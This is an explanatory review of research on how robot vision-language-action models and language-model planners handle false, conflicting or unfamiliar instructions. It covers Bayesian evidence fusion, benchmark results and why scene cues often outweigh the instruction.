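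The scheme depends on well-calibrated covariances. Naveen and colleagues check them with the average normalised estimation error squared (ANEES), which scales each squared error by the stated covariance, as a Kalman filter's gate does with an innovation, and averages the results over many tests. In three dimensions, a well-calibrated model scores 3, and a higher score means overconfidence. In buildings that were not in the training data, the Language Sensor Model scored 3.4. GPT-5.2, when asked to supply the positions and covariances itself, scored 172, though a few very large errors account for much of that average. Widening its covariances by a fixed factor lowered the score to about 4 in familiar buildings but only to about 10 in new ones.

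Naveen and colleagues then fused each model's output with the same recorded camera images. In 44 simulated runs in which the camera saw the target at some point, the average probability at the true location was 22.3% with the Language Sensor Model and 13.0% with the strongest of three baselines built on GPT-5.2.

They also compared the probability each method gave the true location with that of a uniform guess, averaging on a logarithmic scale. The Language Sensor Model gave the true location about 43 times the probability of a uniform guess, the camera alone about half, and each of the three baselines less than a sixth. An overconfident model that picks the wrong table gives almost no probability to the right one, and later images may not restore it. Naveen and colleagues conclude that the robot would have been better off ignoring language than using these baselines.

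That conclusion depends on the measure, because a logarithmic average penalizes confident errors heavily. On the plain average, even the weakest baseline put several times more probability on the target than the camera alone, which put 0.6% there. In ten further runs in which the camera never saw the target, all three baselines beat the camera on the logarithmic measure too, although ten runs are too few to be conclusive. Overconfident language is most clearly a problem when a robot's confident error could do serious harm, such as when it is holding plastic over a stove.

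The system doesn't yet handle conflicts explicitly. It assumes that the table mentioned in the sentence is on the map, so it can't represent the possibility that there is no table. It also combines evidence from words and images without checking whether they disagree. Naveen and colleagues leave the detection of lasting disagreement to future work.

### One burner or two?

Combining evidence makes sense only if all of it concerns the same thing. The owner across the counter may mean a different burner by "left" than the robot does, in which case the instruction and the sensor reading could both be correct.

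Psychologists have studied a similar problem in human perception. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because the audience combines the sound with the sight of a moving mouth. If the puppet were on the far side of the stage, the illusion would fail. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, explained this with a model that estimates whether two signals have one cause ($C=1$) or two ($C=2$):

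$$P(C=1 \mid x_V, x_A) = \frac{p(x_V, x_A \mid C=1)\,p_c}{p(x_V, x_A \mid C=1)\,p_c + p(x_V, x_A \mid C=2)\,(1-p_c)}$$

The signals $x_V$ and $x_A$ are the seen and heard positions, and $p_c$ is the prior probability of a common cause. The model fuses the signals under the common-cause hypothesis, keeps them apart under the separate-causes hypothesis, and averages the two results, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. In the experiment, 19 people saw a flash and heard a tone at the same moment and reported where each came from. The flash shifted the apparent position of the tone towards it, but the effect was weaker when the two were further apart. With four fitted parameters, the model accounted for 97% of the variance in the responses. A model that always fused the signals fitted far worse.

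The same calculation works for the stove. Suppose there is a 10% prior chance that the owner means a burner other than the one under the sensor, and that each burner independently has a 10% chance of being hot. The chance of getting "off" from the owner and "hot" from the sensor is 2.2% if they concern the same burner and 10.1% if they concern different ones. The disagreement therefore raises the chance that the owner means the other burner from 10% to 34%. The burner under the sensor now has a 43% chance of being hot, and the burner the owner means has a 15% chance. A robot that fused the sentence and the reading without checking whether they concerned the same burner would use 22% for both burners.

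Wakayama and Ahmed (2021), in *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing*, built this kind of doubt into a robot's estimates. Their method calculates a probability $\gamma_0$ that a report is false or refers to something else, and mixes the old estimate with the updated one:

$$p(x \mid D) = \gamma_0\, p(x) + (1-\gamma_0)\, p(x \mid D, \text{report valid})$$

They tested it on a simulated Mars rover looking for four rocks with the help of an astronaut whose reports were sometimes wrong.

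| How the rover used the reports | Runs in which it found all four rocks (of 20) | Average number of rocks found |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 0 | 2.4 |
| Trusted them all | 0 | 1.4 |
| Gave them a fixed discount | 14 | 3.4 |
| Kept only the likeliest interpretation | 5 | 2.15 |
| Weighed every interpretation by its probability | 19 | 3.95 |

Trusting every report was worse than having no reports. Committing to the most likely interpretation was also risky, because the rover was unlikely to recover the true location after discarding it. *Observation-Augmented Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Robotic Search and Exploration* (2023) applies the same method to a different exploration task and also finds that it gives better estimates than simply fusing reports that are occasionally wrong.

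The method measures how surprising a report is, which only roughly indicates whether it is false. In one of Wakayama and Ahmed's examples, a false report that was consistent with the rover's existing estimate got a lower $\gamma_0$ than a true report that wasn't.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A goal is neither true nor false, so it has no likelihood in the way that the statement "it is off" does. Averaging it with other evidence would also make no sense. If the owner asks for the left burner and the robot's habits favour the right one, the average is a point in the middle of the stove. A goal can still be evidence about the speaker. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) infers what people want from both what they say and the physical corrections they make to a robot's movements. This treats language as a measurement of a person's preferences, which a thermal sensor can't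 measure.

Even for premises, the error rates are hard to obtain. A manufacturer can test a thermometer thousands of times against a known temperature, but nobody has a comparable record of an owner's remarks about burners. The same owner is also more reliable just after looking at the stove than when relying on a memory from breakfast. In *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization*, Seo and Kia (2023) update an estimate of the person's reliability during the task, and they report good results in simulation. When the error rate is a guess, it is safer to guess high. Wakayama and Ahmed's rover did badly when it assumed fewer false reports than there were, and generally did well when it assumed more. But too much distrust makes extra work for people, such as the person who had to send 61 messages.

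A speaker's errors are also correlated with each other. If the owner says "it is off" twice and the robot counts the second sentence as new evidence, the probability that the burner is hot falls from 22% to 1.5%, though nobody has looked at the stove again. Asking a second person helps less than it seems to. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared how 145 people and five image-recognition networks labeled distorted photographs. The correlation between two people's judgments was about 0.7, and between a person's and a network's about 0.4. A person and a camera therefore make a better pair than two people, but their judgments are still far from independent. The networks in the study are much older than those in today's robots, which may share more of people's mistakes because they learn from more human descriptions.

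A designer can include such a correlation in the formula, as Steyvers and colleagues do, but estimating it takes many cases with known answers. Without that estimate, shared errors are most dangerous when the sources agree. For example, a glass hob can be hot without glowing. If the owner and the robot's camera both judge it cold because it looks dark, their agreement should count as only one observation, like that of the two frozen sensors on the aircraft near Perpignan. If the owner and the camera are each right 95% of the time and the robot treats them as independent, it will underestimate the risk that the hob is hot by a factor of about 19.

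With only two channels, the owner and the thermal sensor, a vote can't settle a disagreement. Bayes' rule does return an answer, but the assumed figures decide it:

| Change to the burner example | Probability that the burner is hot |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The sensor reads "hot" for 0.5% of cold burners, not 2% | 54% |
| The owner is right 80% of the time, not 95% | 58% |
| Half of all burners are hot, not one in ten | 72% |
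| A second "hot" reading, if the sensor's errors are random | 93% |
| A second "hot" reading, if a faulty sensor would simply repeat its error | 22% |

All of these figures are plausible for some kitchen, and the probability can be above or below one half depending on which are used. A third source of evidence would often help more than better figures for the first two. For example, a camera image of the knob in the "off" position supports the owner's claim without counting much against the sensor, since the burner may still be cooling.

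## What do current models do when the instruction is false?

In most published tests, a VLA model that receives a false instruction starts moving anyway and often completes the task it learned for that scene. Researchers test this by changing the instruction without changing the scene, and most use LIBERO tasks.

### A few changed words

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, built a benchmark, ICBench, by changing as few words as possible in the instructions for 30 LIBERO tasks. They made four kinds of change:

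- a false description of the object, so that "pick up the black bowl" becomes "pick up the white bowl"
- a false description of the destination, such as "place it on the black plate" when no plate is black
- both false descriptions together
- a different spatial relation, so that "put the block on the table" becomes "put the block under the table"

They ran each version 50 times on three models: π0 and π0.5, which are predecessors of π0.7, and OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of the open model OpenVLA. Their Linguistic Grounding Score (LGS) is the drop in success that the change causes:

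$$\mathrm{LGS}(\tilde{\ell}) = \mathrm{SR}(\ell) - \mathrm{SR}(\tilde{\ell})$$

Here $\mathrm{SR}(\ell)$ is the percentage of runs in which the robot completes the original task when given the true instruction $\ell$, and $\mathrm{SR}(\tilde{\ell})$ is the percentage in which it completes that same task when given the false instruction $\tilde{\ell}$. The score is about 0 for a model that ignores the changed words, and 97 for a model that succeeds 97% of the time with the true instruction and never with the false one.

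Most scores were close to 0. In 31 of the 36 combinations of model, task suite and type of change, the robot completed the original task in at least 90% of runs. With a false description of the object in LIBERO-Spatial, for example, π0.5's success rate fell from 97.4% to 96.2%, a score of 1.2. The largest drop was for π0 in LIBERO-Goal, where changing the spatial relation lowered success from 95.8% to 76.4%. A few scores were slightly negative, which is within chance variation when each success rate comes from 500 runs.

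The LIBERO-Goal results are the most informative because a model needs the instruction to choose a task in that suite. OpenVLA-OFT still completed the original task in 98.2% of runs when the destination's description was false. The unchanged words were probably enough for it to identify one of the suite's ten familiar tasks despite the false word.

The fourth kind of change differs from the others because replacing "on" with "under" alters the goal. A robot that still puts the block on the table has disobeyed the instruction, whether or not it has also missed a false premise.

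Zhang and colleagues also tested π0 on a real arm, where the task was to put a blue cube into an open drawer. They report that π0 often completed the task when the instruction named a colour or spatial relation that didn't fit the scene, but they give no counts. When they adjusted the model to give the instruction more influence, the arm hovered or closed its gripper on nothing. They call these outcomes "deserved failures" and treat them as signs that the policy had detected the inconsistency. However, the gripper may have closed on nothing because the arm reached for the cube and missed.

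### Failing without giving up

Hou and colleagues designed ConflictVLA-Bench to tell these possibilities apart. It includes four types of conflict: absent objects, false spatial relations, physically impossible actions, and instructions that contradict themselves. Each instruction has one or more steps and one or more false elements. The robot receives it in two forms, once as written and once after a request to check the premises and hold back if they conflict. Eight models attempted every version from five starting states, for about 14,500 runs per model.

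Three measures compare each conflict run with the same model's valid run from the same starting state:

$$\text{approach} = \min\left(1, \frac{A^-}{A^+}\right), \qquad \text{similarity} = e^{-\bar{d}/10\,\text{cm}}, \qquad \text{suppression} = \max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{I^-}{I^+}\right)$$

A plus sign marks the valid run and a minus sign the conflict run.

- Target approach compares how much closer the gripper gets to the original object, $A$, in the two runs. If it closes 28 cm of the distance in the valid run and 21 cm in the conflict run, the ratio is 0.75.
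- Trajectory similarity depends on $\bar{d}$, the average distance between the gripper's two paths after an algorithm has aligned them in time. A gap of 1 cm gives 0.90 and a gap of 5 cm gives 0.61. The early version covers only the first 20 actions.
- Action suppression is the proportion by which the average size of the movements, $I$, falls. It is 0 if the robot moves as vigorously as usual and 1 if it doesn't move.

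The table shows results for runs in which the model was not asked to check premises. Its last three columns cover only conflict runs in which the robot failed the original task but had completed it in the paired valid run.

| Model | Completes the task, true instruction | Completes the original task, false instruction | Target approach when it fails | Early similarity when it fails | Action suppression when it fails |
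|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

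OpenVLA had the lowest completion rate, but this makes it look more cautious than it was. When it failed, its gripper still made 69% of its usual approach to the original object on average, and its movements were only 37% smaller. Hou and colleagues call this pattern Failed Persistence, meaning that the robot keeps acting as though it were pursuing the original task but doesn't complete it. Some robots that failed never got near the object, but for every model, the gripper made about 90% or more of its usual approach in the top quarter of failed runs.

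Early similarity is the weakest evidence of the three measures. Both runs start with the arm in the same position, so even a motionless arm can score well. If the arm moves 8 cm in a straight line during the first 20 actions of the valid run, a motionless arm is 4 cm away from it on average and scores 0.67. Target approach is more convincing because a motionless arm would score 0. But when only the last step of a long instruction has a false premise, a robot that carried out the valid steps and then stopped would also approach the object.

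The type of conflict affected how often robots completed the original task. Averaged over the eight models, they did so in 70% of runs with self-contradictory instructions, 64% with absent objects, 51% with false spatial relations and 47% with impossible actions. A robot can detect a self-contradiction from the instruction alone, yet π0.5 completed the original task in 93.8% of those runs, compared with 95.0% when the instruction was valid. Average suppression was between 0.11 and 0.13 for all four types of conflict, so the lower completion rate for impossible actions doesn't mean that robots were stopping.

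Asking the model to check the premises didn't reliably help. Only four of the eight models approached the target less, and none improved on every measure of movement. For two models, the request reduced completion of the original task more when the instruction was true than when it was false. OpenVLA's completion rate fell by 20.2 percentage points with true instructions and 5.4 points with false ones, while π0-FAST's fell by 38.8 and 20.8 points.

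### Tasks that nobody requested

Both benchmarks score only completion of the original task, so neither records whether the robot completed a different one. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked after every step whether the robot had completed any of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. They counted a robot as not having started only if its arm stayed within 5 cm of its initial position, touched nothing and completed none of the tasks.

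In one study, two versions of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 received impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". The robot started in all 400 runs, and it completed one of the ten tasks in 61% of runs with one version and 73% with the other. When one of the versions was given instructions that named absent objects, the robot started every time and completed some task in 63.5% of runs.

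The same two versions followed possible instructions well. When given the instruction for a different task in the same scene, they completed that task in 92% and 96% of runs. In these tests, the instruction determined which task the robot did, but the robot did a task whatever the instruction was.

Jang and colleagues also left the instruction empty, and all six models they tested moved in every run. π0.5 completed some task in 94% of these runs, most often by putting the bowl on the plate, but it completed the original task in only 9%. It succeeded in 96% of runs with the original instructions, so the Linguistic Grounding Score formula would give it 87 for the empty-instruction runs, close to the maximum. A high score can therefore mean that the robot did a different task that nobody requested.

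Adding "if no task is given do not move" did not stop any of the six models when the instruction was empty or meaningless. In three of them, it increased the number of unrequested tasks. It also cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small open model, on its ordinary tasks from 75.5% to 1%. Jang and colleagues conclude that the models process such a sentence as part of the task description rather than as a condition on acting. They tried only one wording, but the result agrees with what Hou and colleagues found for requests to check premises.

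Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Leap-VLA*, saw similar behaviour in their own model. They paired LIBERO-Goal scenes with instructions from other suites that named at least one object missing from the scene. A version trained only on successful demonstrations kept handling objects in nearly every run. In one run it grasped an unrelated plate, and in another it knocked over a bottle. They judged this version from its recorded behaviour and did not measure its motion.

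### Could the robot be helping?

Fetching the black bowl may be a good response to a request for a white one, because an owner who misremembered the colour would probably be pleased. But an observer can't tell from the movement alone whether the robot reinterpreted the request charitably or failed to use the word "white".

But the two explanations predict different behavior in other situations. A robot that reinterprets instructions charitably should not fetch the bowl when the instruction names random objects, and it should fetch a different object if the owner asks for one that is there. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Encoded but Not in Control*.

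When the object names in LIBERO-Spatial instructions were replaced with random nouns, π0.5 completed the original task in 99.0% of runs and GR00T N1.7 in 96.6%, almost the same as with the true instructions. The altered instructions gave no indication that the speaker wanted the black bowl. Random nouns had more effect in LIBERO-Goal, where success fell to 81.5% for π0.5 and 75.2% for GR00T N1.7.

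The researchers then asked for a different object that was visible and within reach in LIBERO-Object. Four models, including two that also learn to predict future video, went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs. In six scenes with real robots, π0.5 completed the task with the original object in 74.2% of runs and with the requested one in 5.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%. These instructions contained no false premise, so the errors can't be explained as charitable interpretations of a mistaken request.

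This makes it unlikely that the model is trying to guess what the user meant in scenes it associates with a single task. That explanation is harder to rule out in LIBERO-Goal, where GR00T does follow a changed instruction, although moving a bowl would be a strange way to interpret "eat the cream cheese". Even a well-meant substitution can go wrong if the robot doesn't tell the owner about it. For example, the owner may have asked for the white bowl because it is heatproof and the black one is plastic.

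### Planners that can refuse in words

Some robots use a separate vision-language model as a planner to turn the owner's request into a description of what the robot should do. A planner can output a refusal or a question. Yeke and colleagues tested six such models on 6,069 instructions about 1,250 photographs. Every instruction called for abstention. Another language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, classified each response as acting or abstaining, and its classifications matched people's in 97.5% of a sample of 200.

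| Model | Abstained, all instructions | Abstained, object absent | Abstained, goal already achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | 16.5% | 31.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 7.6% |

Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, the only one of the six models made for robots, came fourth. All six did better when the object was absent than when the goal was already achieved. They did worst when several objects matched the description, abstaining in only 2.6% of those cases on average.

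When GPT-5.4 failed to abstain, it most often picked one of several possible objects without asking which one was meant. In 430 cases it invented an object. One response described picking up a red card beside a box, though the photograph showed no such card. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4 Mini, which abstained on 14.2% of instructions with no reasoning and 9.8% at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may lead a model to devise a workaround when it should conclude that no valid action exists.

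Prompting worked much better for planners than for VLA models. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, telling the model when to abstain raised Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8% and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.3%. The low initial rates are therefore partly due to the default prompt, which told each model to respond "as the robot attempting to complete the task" and didn't mention refusal.

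The high rates need the same caution because every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. Hou and colleagues also tested valid tasks and found that their prompt harmed performance on them. Without a similar test, a rate of 90.8% doesn't show whether the planner would still fetch a bowl that is on the table.

Some responses counted as failures are reasonable. In 287 cases, GPT-5.4 proposed searching for a missing object and then carrying out the task. A photograph shows only part of a home, so a robot that can't see the requested cup might do well to look in the next room before refusing. The benchmark has only still images, so a planner can't look again to check.

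### Newer and proprietary models

Google's robot models have changed since that test. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark alongside Gemini Robotics 2. It measures whether the reasoning model that directs the VLA model can predict if a task is possible and whether it asks a person for help when uncertain. This is close to the ability that Yeke and colleagues tested. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports large gains for the new reasoning model in following safety instructions and detecting nearby people, but a model can do both and still miss a false premise. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer VLA model.

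The movement tests described above cover open models and don't include Gemini. Most of the results come from versions fine-tuned on LIBERO's short list of instructions. For such a model, a false instruction is also an unfamiliar one, and fine-tuning has done little to teach it what a single changed word means. A model trained on a much wider range of instructions might respond differently. The real-robot results of Jiang and colleagues show that the neglect of changed words also occurs outside simulation, but their instructions were true. The main evidence on false instructions with real hardware is the cube-and-drawer trial by Zhang and colleagues, which has no published counts.

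## Why does the scene usually outweigh the words?

In most robot training data, the camera image is enough to predict what the demonstrator will do, because each scene comes with only one task or a few. If every demonstration with a cabinet in view has the instruction "open the cabinet", a model can learn to open cabinets without using the words. Researchers call it a vision shortcut when a policy infers the task from the scene and neglects the instruction. The shortcut has almost no effect on the model's performance in training and causes failures only when someone asks for a different task in a familiar scene.

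### How little the instruction adds

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, and Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, analyse the shortcut with Bayes' rule. For an observation $o$, an instruction $l$ and an action $a$,

$$P(a \mid o, l) \propto P(a \mid o)\,P(l \mid a, o)$$

The first factor is the vision-only prior, which is how probable each action is in this scene before any instruction. The second is how probable the instruction would be if that action were the right one, and it should shift probability towards actions that fit the words. But when a scene has only ever had one instruction, the image alone predicts that instruction, so the second factor is the same for every action and only the prior matters.

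Information theory puts a limit on what the words can contribute. The information that an instruction gives about the action, beyond what the image gives, can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known:

$$I(a; l \mid o) \le H(l \mid o)$$

*APT* (2026) shows that the training loss of the best model without language exceeds the full model's by at most the entropy of the task given the scene. This limit is 3.3 bits if ten tasks are equally common in a scene, 0.29 bits if one task makes up 95% of the demonstrations and another 5%, and zero if there is only one task. When one task dominates a scene, training therefore hardly penalises a model for ignoring the instruction, although the bound does not mean that the model will ignore it.

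Lian and colleagues tested the idea by training a model with the instructions masked. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks with a humanoid robot, it succeeded in 44.6% of runs, compared with 47.8% for the same architecture with instructions. On LIBERO, the masked model scored 90.2% in the Spatial suite, 99.6% in Object and 86.0% in Long. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, it scored 9.8%, about what it would get by picking a task at random, compared with 97.4% for the model with instructions.

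Lian and colleagues also trained on two large collections of real-robot demonstrations, where the loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The loss without instructions is about 60% higher, so instructions carry some information in more varied data, although Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable.

Fang and colleagues instead took ordinarily trained models and removed the instruction at test time. They also built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks that pairs LIBERO scenes with feasible instructions that differ from those used in training. The last two columns of the table show what the models did on these tasks.

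| Model | LIBERO success, with instruction | LIBERO success, no instruction | LIBERO-CF: completes the requested task | LIBERO-CF: completes the scene's original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Removing the instruction is a poor test of whether a model follows it, as the π0 row shows. Success collapsed without an instruction, which suggests that π0 depends on it. Yet when π0 was given an instruction for a different task, it was still more than four times as likely to complete the original task as the requested one.

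The models could often do the requested task. When Fang and colleagues removed the original object from the scenes in one suite, average success with the same instructions rose from 20% to 40%. In tests on a real arm, they trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and zero, one or two of each alternative. Across four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 trials, respectively. The extra demonstrations also taught some of the movements, but one or two per task would hardly have helped this much if the model had mainly lacked skill.

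The format of the data adds to the imbalance because one demonstration can contain hundreds or thousands of pairs of images and actions but usually only one instruction, as Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *LA4VLA*. They trained a policy on short movements such as "lower the object" and then changed only the image. The policy moved in the instructed direction 98% of the time with the matching image, but only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, with an image from a movement in the opposite direction.

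### Two cues that disagree

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) use a method from the psychology of perception to measure how much weight models give to an image and a sentence that conflict. They give a model two cues to the same quantity, make the cues disagree slightly, and infer the weight of each from the model's answer.

In Xie and Alanwar's first experiment, six vision-language models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line. An image showed the marker as a blob with one of six levels of blur and noise. A sentence gave the position as an interval with one of six widths, from an exact value to half the line. Xie and Alanwar measured how accurately each model used either cue alone, then calculated the weight an ideal observer would give each cue, by the same logic as inverse-variance weighting.

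All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal observer did, but they adjusted too little. If the ideal weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and a model's rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the model's slope is 0.5. The measured slopes ranged from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B. These figures assume that every position in the stated interval is equally likely. If the ideal observer treats the sentence as a bell curve instead, two of the models have slopes of 0.99, almost a perfect match.

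The average weights also hide differences between single trials. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated interval. A weight of 0.3 on the image often meant that the model took its answer from the sentence in most trials and from the image in the rest. Much of the apparent fusion was therefore a choice between cues.

A second experiment used images that contradicted general knowledge. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, and asked models for the colour of "the banana" or of "the object". On clear photographs, the models reported the visible colour in 64% to 79% of cases. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by only 0.04 to 0.09, though the effect grew in relative terms for five of the six models as the colour faded.

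Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found that vision-language models also tended to follow the image when told to disregard it. Shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are, five models answered correctly 18% to 56% of the time. The correct answers depended on a small group of attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. Disabling 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads switched 68% to 96% of these answers to the visible colour, but affected at most 7.5% of answers to questions about what the image showed. Most VLA models are built from vision-language models, so some of the scene's influence may predate any robot training, although answers to questions are only indirect evidence about movement.

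Xie and Alanwar's third experiment tested movement. They ran OpenVLA-OFT for 21,350 episodes, keeping each scene fixed and swapping in the instruction for another task that was possible there. In LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, the robot completed the swapped-in task in 97% of episodes, and in 74% when the instruction was cut down to its content words. In LIBERO-Object, where each task has its own arrangement of objects, the robot completed the swapped-in task in 0% to 1% of episodes and the scene's own task in 97% to 100%. It also completed the scene's own task in at least 97% of episodes when the instruction was gibberish.

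A single version trained on all four suites behaved the same way, with 98% in LIBERO-Goal and 0% in LIBERO-Object. The same weights therefore followed the instruction in one kind of scene but not in another. This rules out a simple explanation based on the model's design, such as image tokens greatly outnumbering word tokens, because that is true in both suites.

π0.5 matched the 97% in LIBERO-Goal but behaved differently in LIBERO-Object. It completed the swapped-in task in 28% of episodes, the scene's own task in 30%, and neither in the remaining 42%. It had kept some dependence on the redundant instruction, which then interfered with the scene when the two disagreed. The exact split is uncertain, because in Fang and colleagues' test with other instructions for LIBERO-Object scenes, π0.5 completed the requested task in 5.8% of runs and the original in 66.8%.

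A cue that predicts the task does not always become a shortcut. Xie and Alanwar tried to create one by fine-tuning OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square painted in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square alone was enough to identify the task, but the policy never learned to use it. When the square and the instruction conflicted, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a control version trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task that matched the square in only 7% to 8% of episodes.

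They argue that OpenVLA could already use the instruction, and once it had fitted the data that way, the square could not improve the fit. A cue that the model can already use can therefore prevent it from learning another that is just as informative. In LIBERO-Object, the cue with this advantage is the layout, which the vision encoder already represents. This failed manipulation was their only direct change to the training data, so their claim that redundancy causes models to ignore instructions rests mainly on comparing three simulation suites.

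Models do learn to rely on other visual cues. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks filmed from different angles, then swapped the angles. Some models ignored the instruction and did the task that matched the camera angle. SmolVLA never did, but it began to when the researchers replaced its vision-language model, and the effect was strongest with PaliGemma, which π0 is built on. All the versions were trained on the same demonstrations, so the data make a shortcut possible but don't determine whether a model uses it. Models may have learned to use the camera angle but not the painted square because the angle changes the whole image, while the square changes only a corner.

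### Instructions that retrieve a trajectory

These models encode the instruction even when they fail to follow it. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of policies that kept reaching for the wrong object. The classifiers could identify the requested object with high accuracy, although that information rarely controlled the arm.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that an instruction retrieves a familiar movement, which vision then adapts to the scene. They changed LIBERO instructions or object positions in 381 runs with π0.5 and labelled what the robot did. In 69% of runs it carried out a demonstrated behaviour, usually the scene's original task but sometimes another task from training or a mixture. It did what was asked, or nearly so, in 27%, and its movements had no recognisable pattern in 4%.

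The clearest evidence that the robot still uses vision comes from nine runs in which Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm followed the shift accurately but reached for the wrong object, which now stood where the requested one used to be. A robot replaying fixed coordinates would have missed both objects.

In another experiment, researchers replaced the internal state that π0.5 passes to its action generator with the state from a different task. In 109 of 200 runs, the arm ended up nearer the other task's object, which never happened in the control runs. But the arm never completed the other task. The transplanted state also contained visual information as well as the instruction, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the words.

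In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated two routes by which an instruction can affect the arm. On one route, information from the instruction passes into the image tokens, where it helps the model locate the named object, and then from the image tokens to the action generator. On the other, it passes directly to the action generator. They moved the requested object and blocked each route in turn. With neither route blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. It never reached the object when the route through the image was blocked, but reached it in 64 runs when the direct route was blocked.

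The direct route was pulling the arm towards the place where the object had stood in training. Blocking this route made almost no difference in unchanged scenes, where the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 runs. In these tests, the same words directed the arm towards both the remembered location and the object's current position. The first effect was stronger, so this was not a case of the scene outweighing the words.

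### Three ways to strengthen the instruction

Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), from Fang and colleagues, changes the model's output and leaves its weights alone. The robot computes two actions, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

Suppose the model would move the gripper 4 cm to the left without an instruction and 2 cm to the left with one. The instruction shifts the action 2 cm to the right. A guidance scale $\omega$ of 1 leaves that shift unchanged and gives the model's ordinary action. A scale of 3 triples the shift to 6 cm, so the gripper moves 2 cm to the right. In terms of Bayes' rule, scaling the shift resembles raising $P(l \mid a, o)$ to the power $\omega$.

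The action without an instruction can come from the same model with the words removed, or from a second model trained only on images. On LIBERO-CF, using the same model raised π0.5's success at the requested task from 13.2% to 16.8%, and using the image-only model raised it to 21.7%. Completion of the original task fell from 60.9% to 43.5% and 36.2%, respectively, so the robot was still more likely to do the wrong task than the right one. On a real arm, using the image-only model raised average success by 17.2 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%, because there is little to amplify when the instruction hardly changes the action.

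Amplification can also make a model perform worse. When Zhang, Li and colleagues applied the first version to π0.5 at the recommended scale of 1.5, the model's success rate on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%. Amplification could also make the robot more likely to go to remembered locations. The arm reached a moved can of alphabet soup in 21 of 50 runs without CAG, but in only 5 with it.

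Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, varied the scale for the version with a second model. In their demonstrations, the robot put cubes on plates of the same colour, and in the test they told it to mix colours. The table gives success on the mixed pairs, with success on the demonstrated pairs in brackets.

| Model and fine-tuning | Scale 1 | Scale 1.5 | Scale 3 | Scale 5 |
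|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, training a small set of added weights | 46.3% (100%) | 55.8% (100%) | 64.3% (100%) | 66.5% (96.3%) |
| π0.5, with part of the network frozen | 21.1% (99%) | 22.7% (98.7%) | 19.8% (95.5%) | 15.7% (83%) |
| π0, training a small set of added weights | 1.0% (97.5%) | 2.5% (96.5%) | 5.0% (81%) | 2.7% (57%) |

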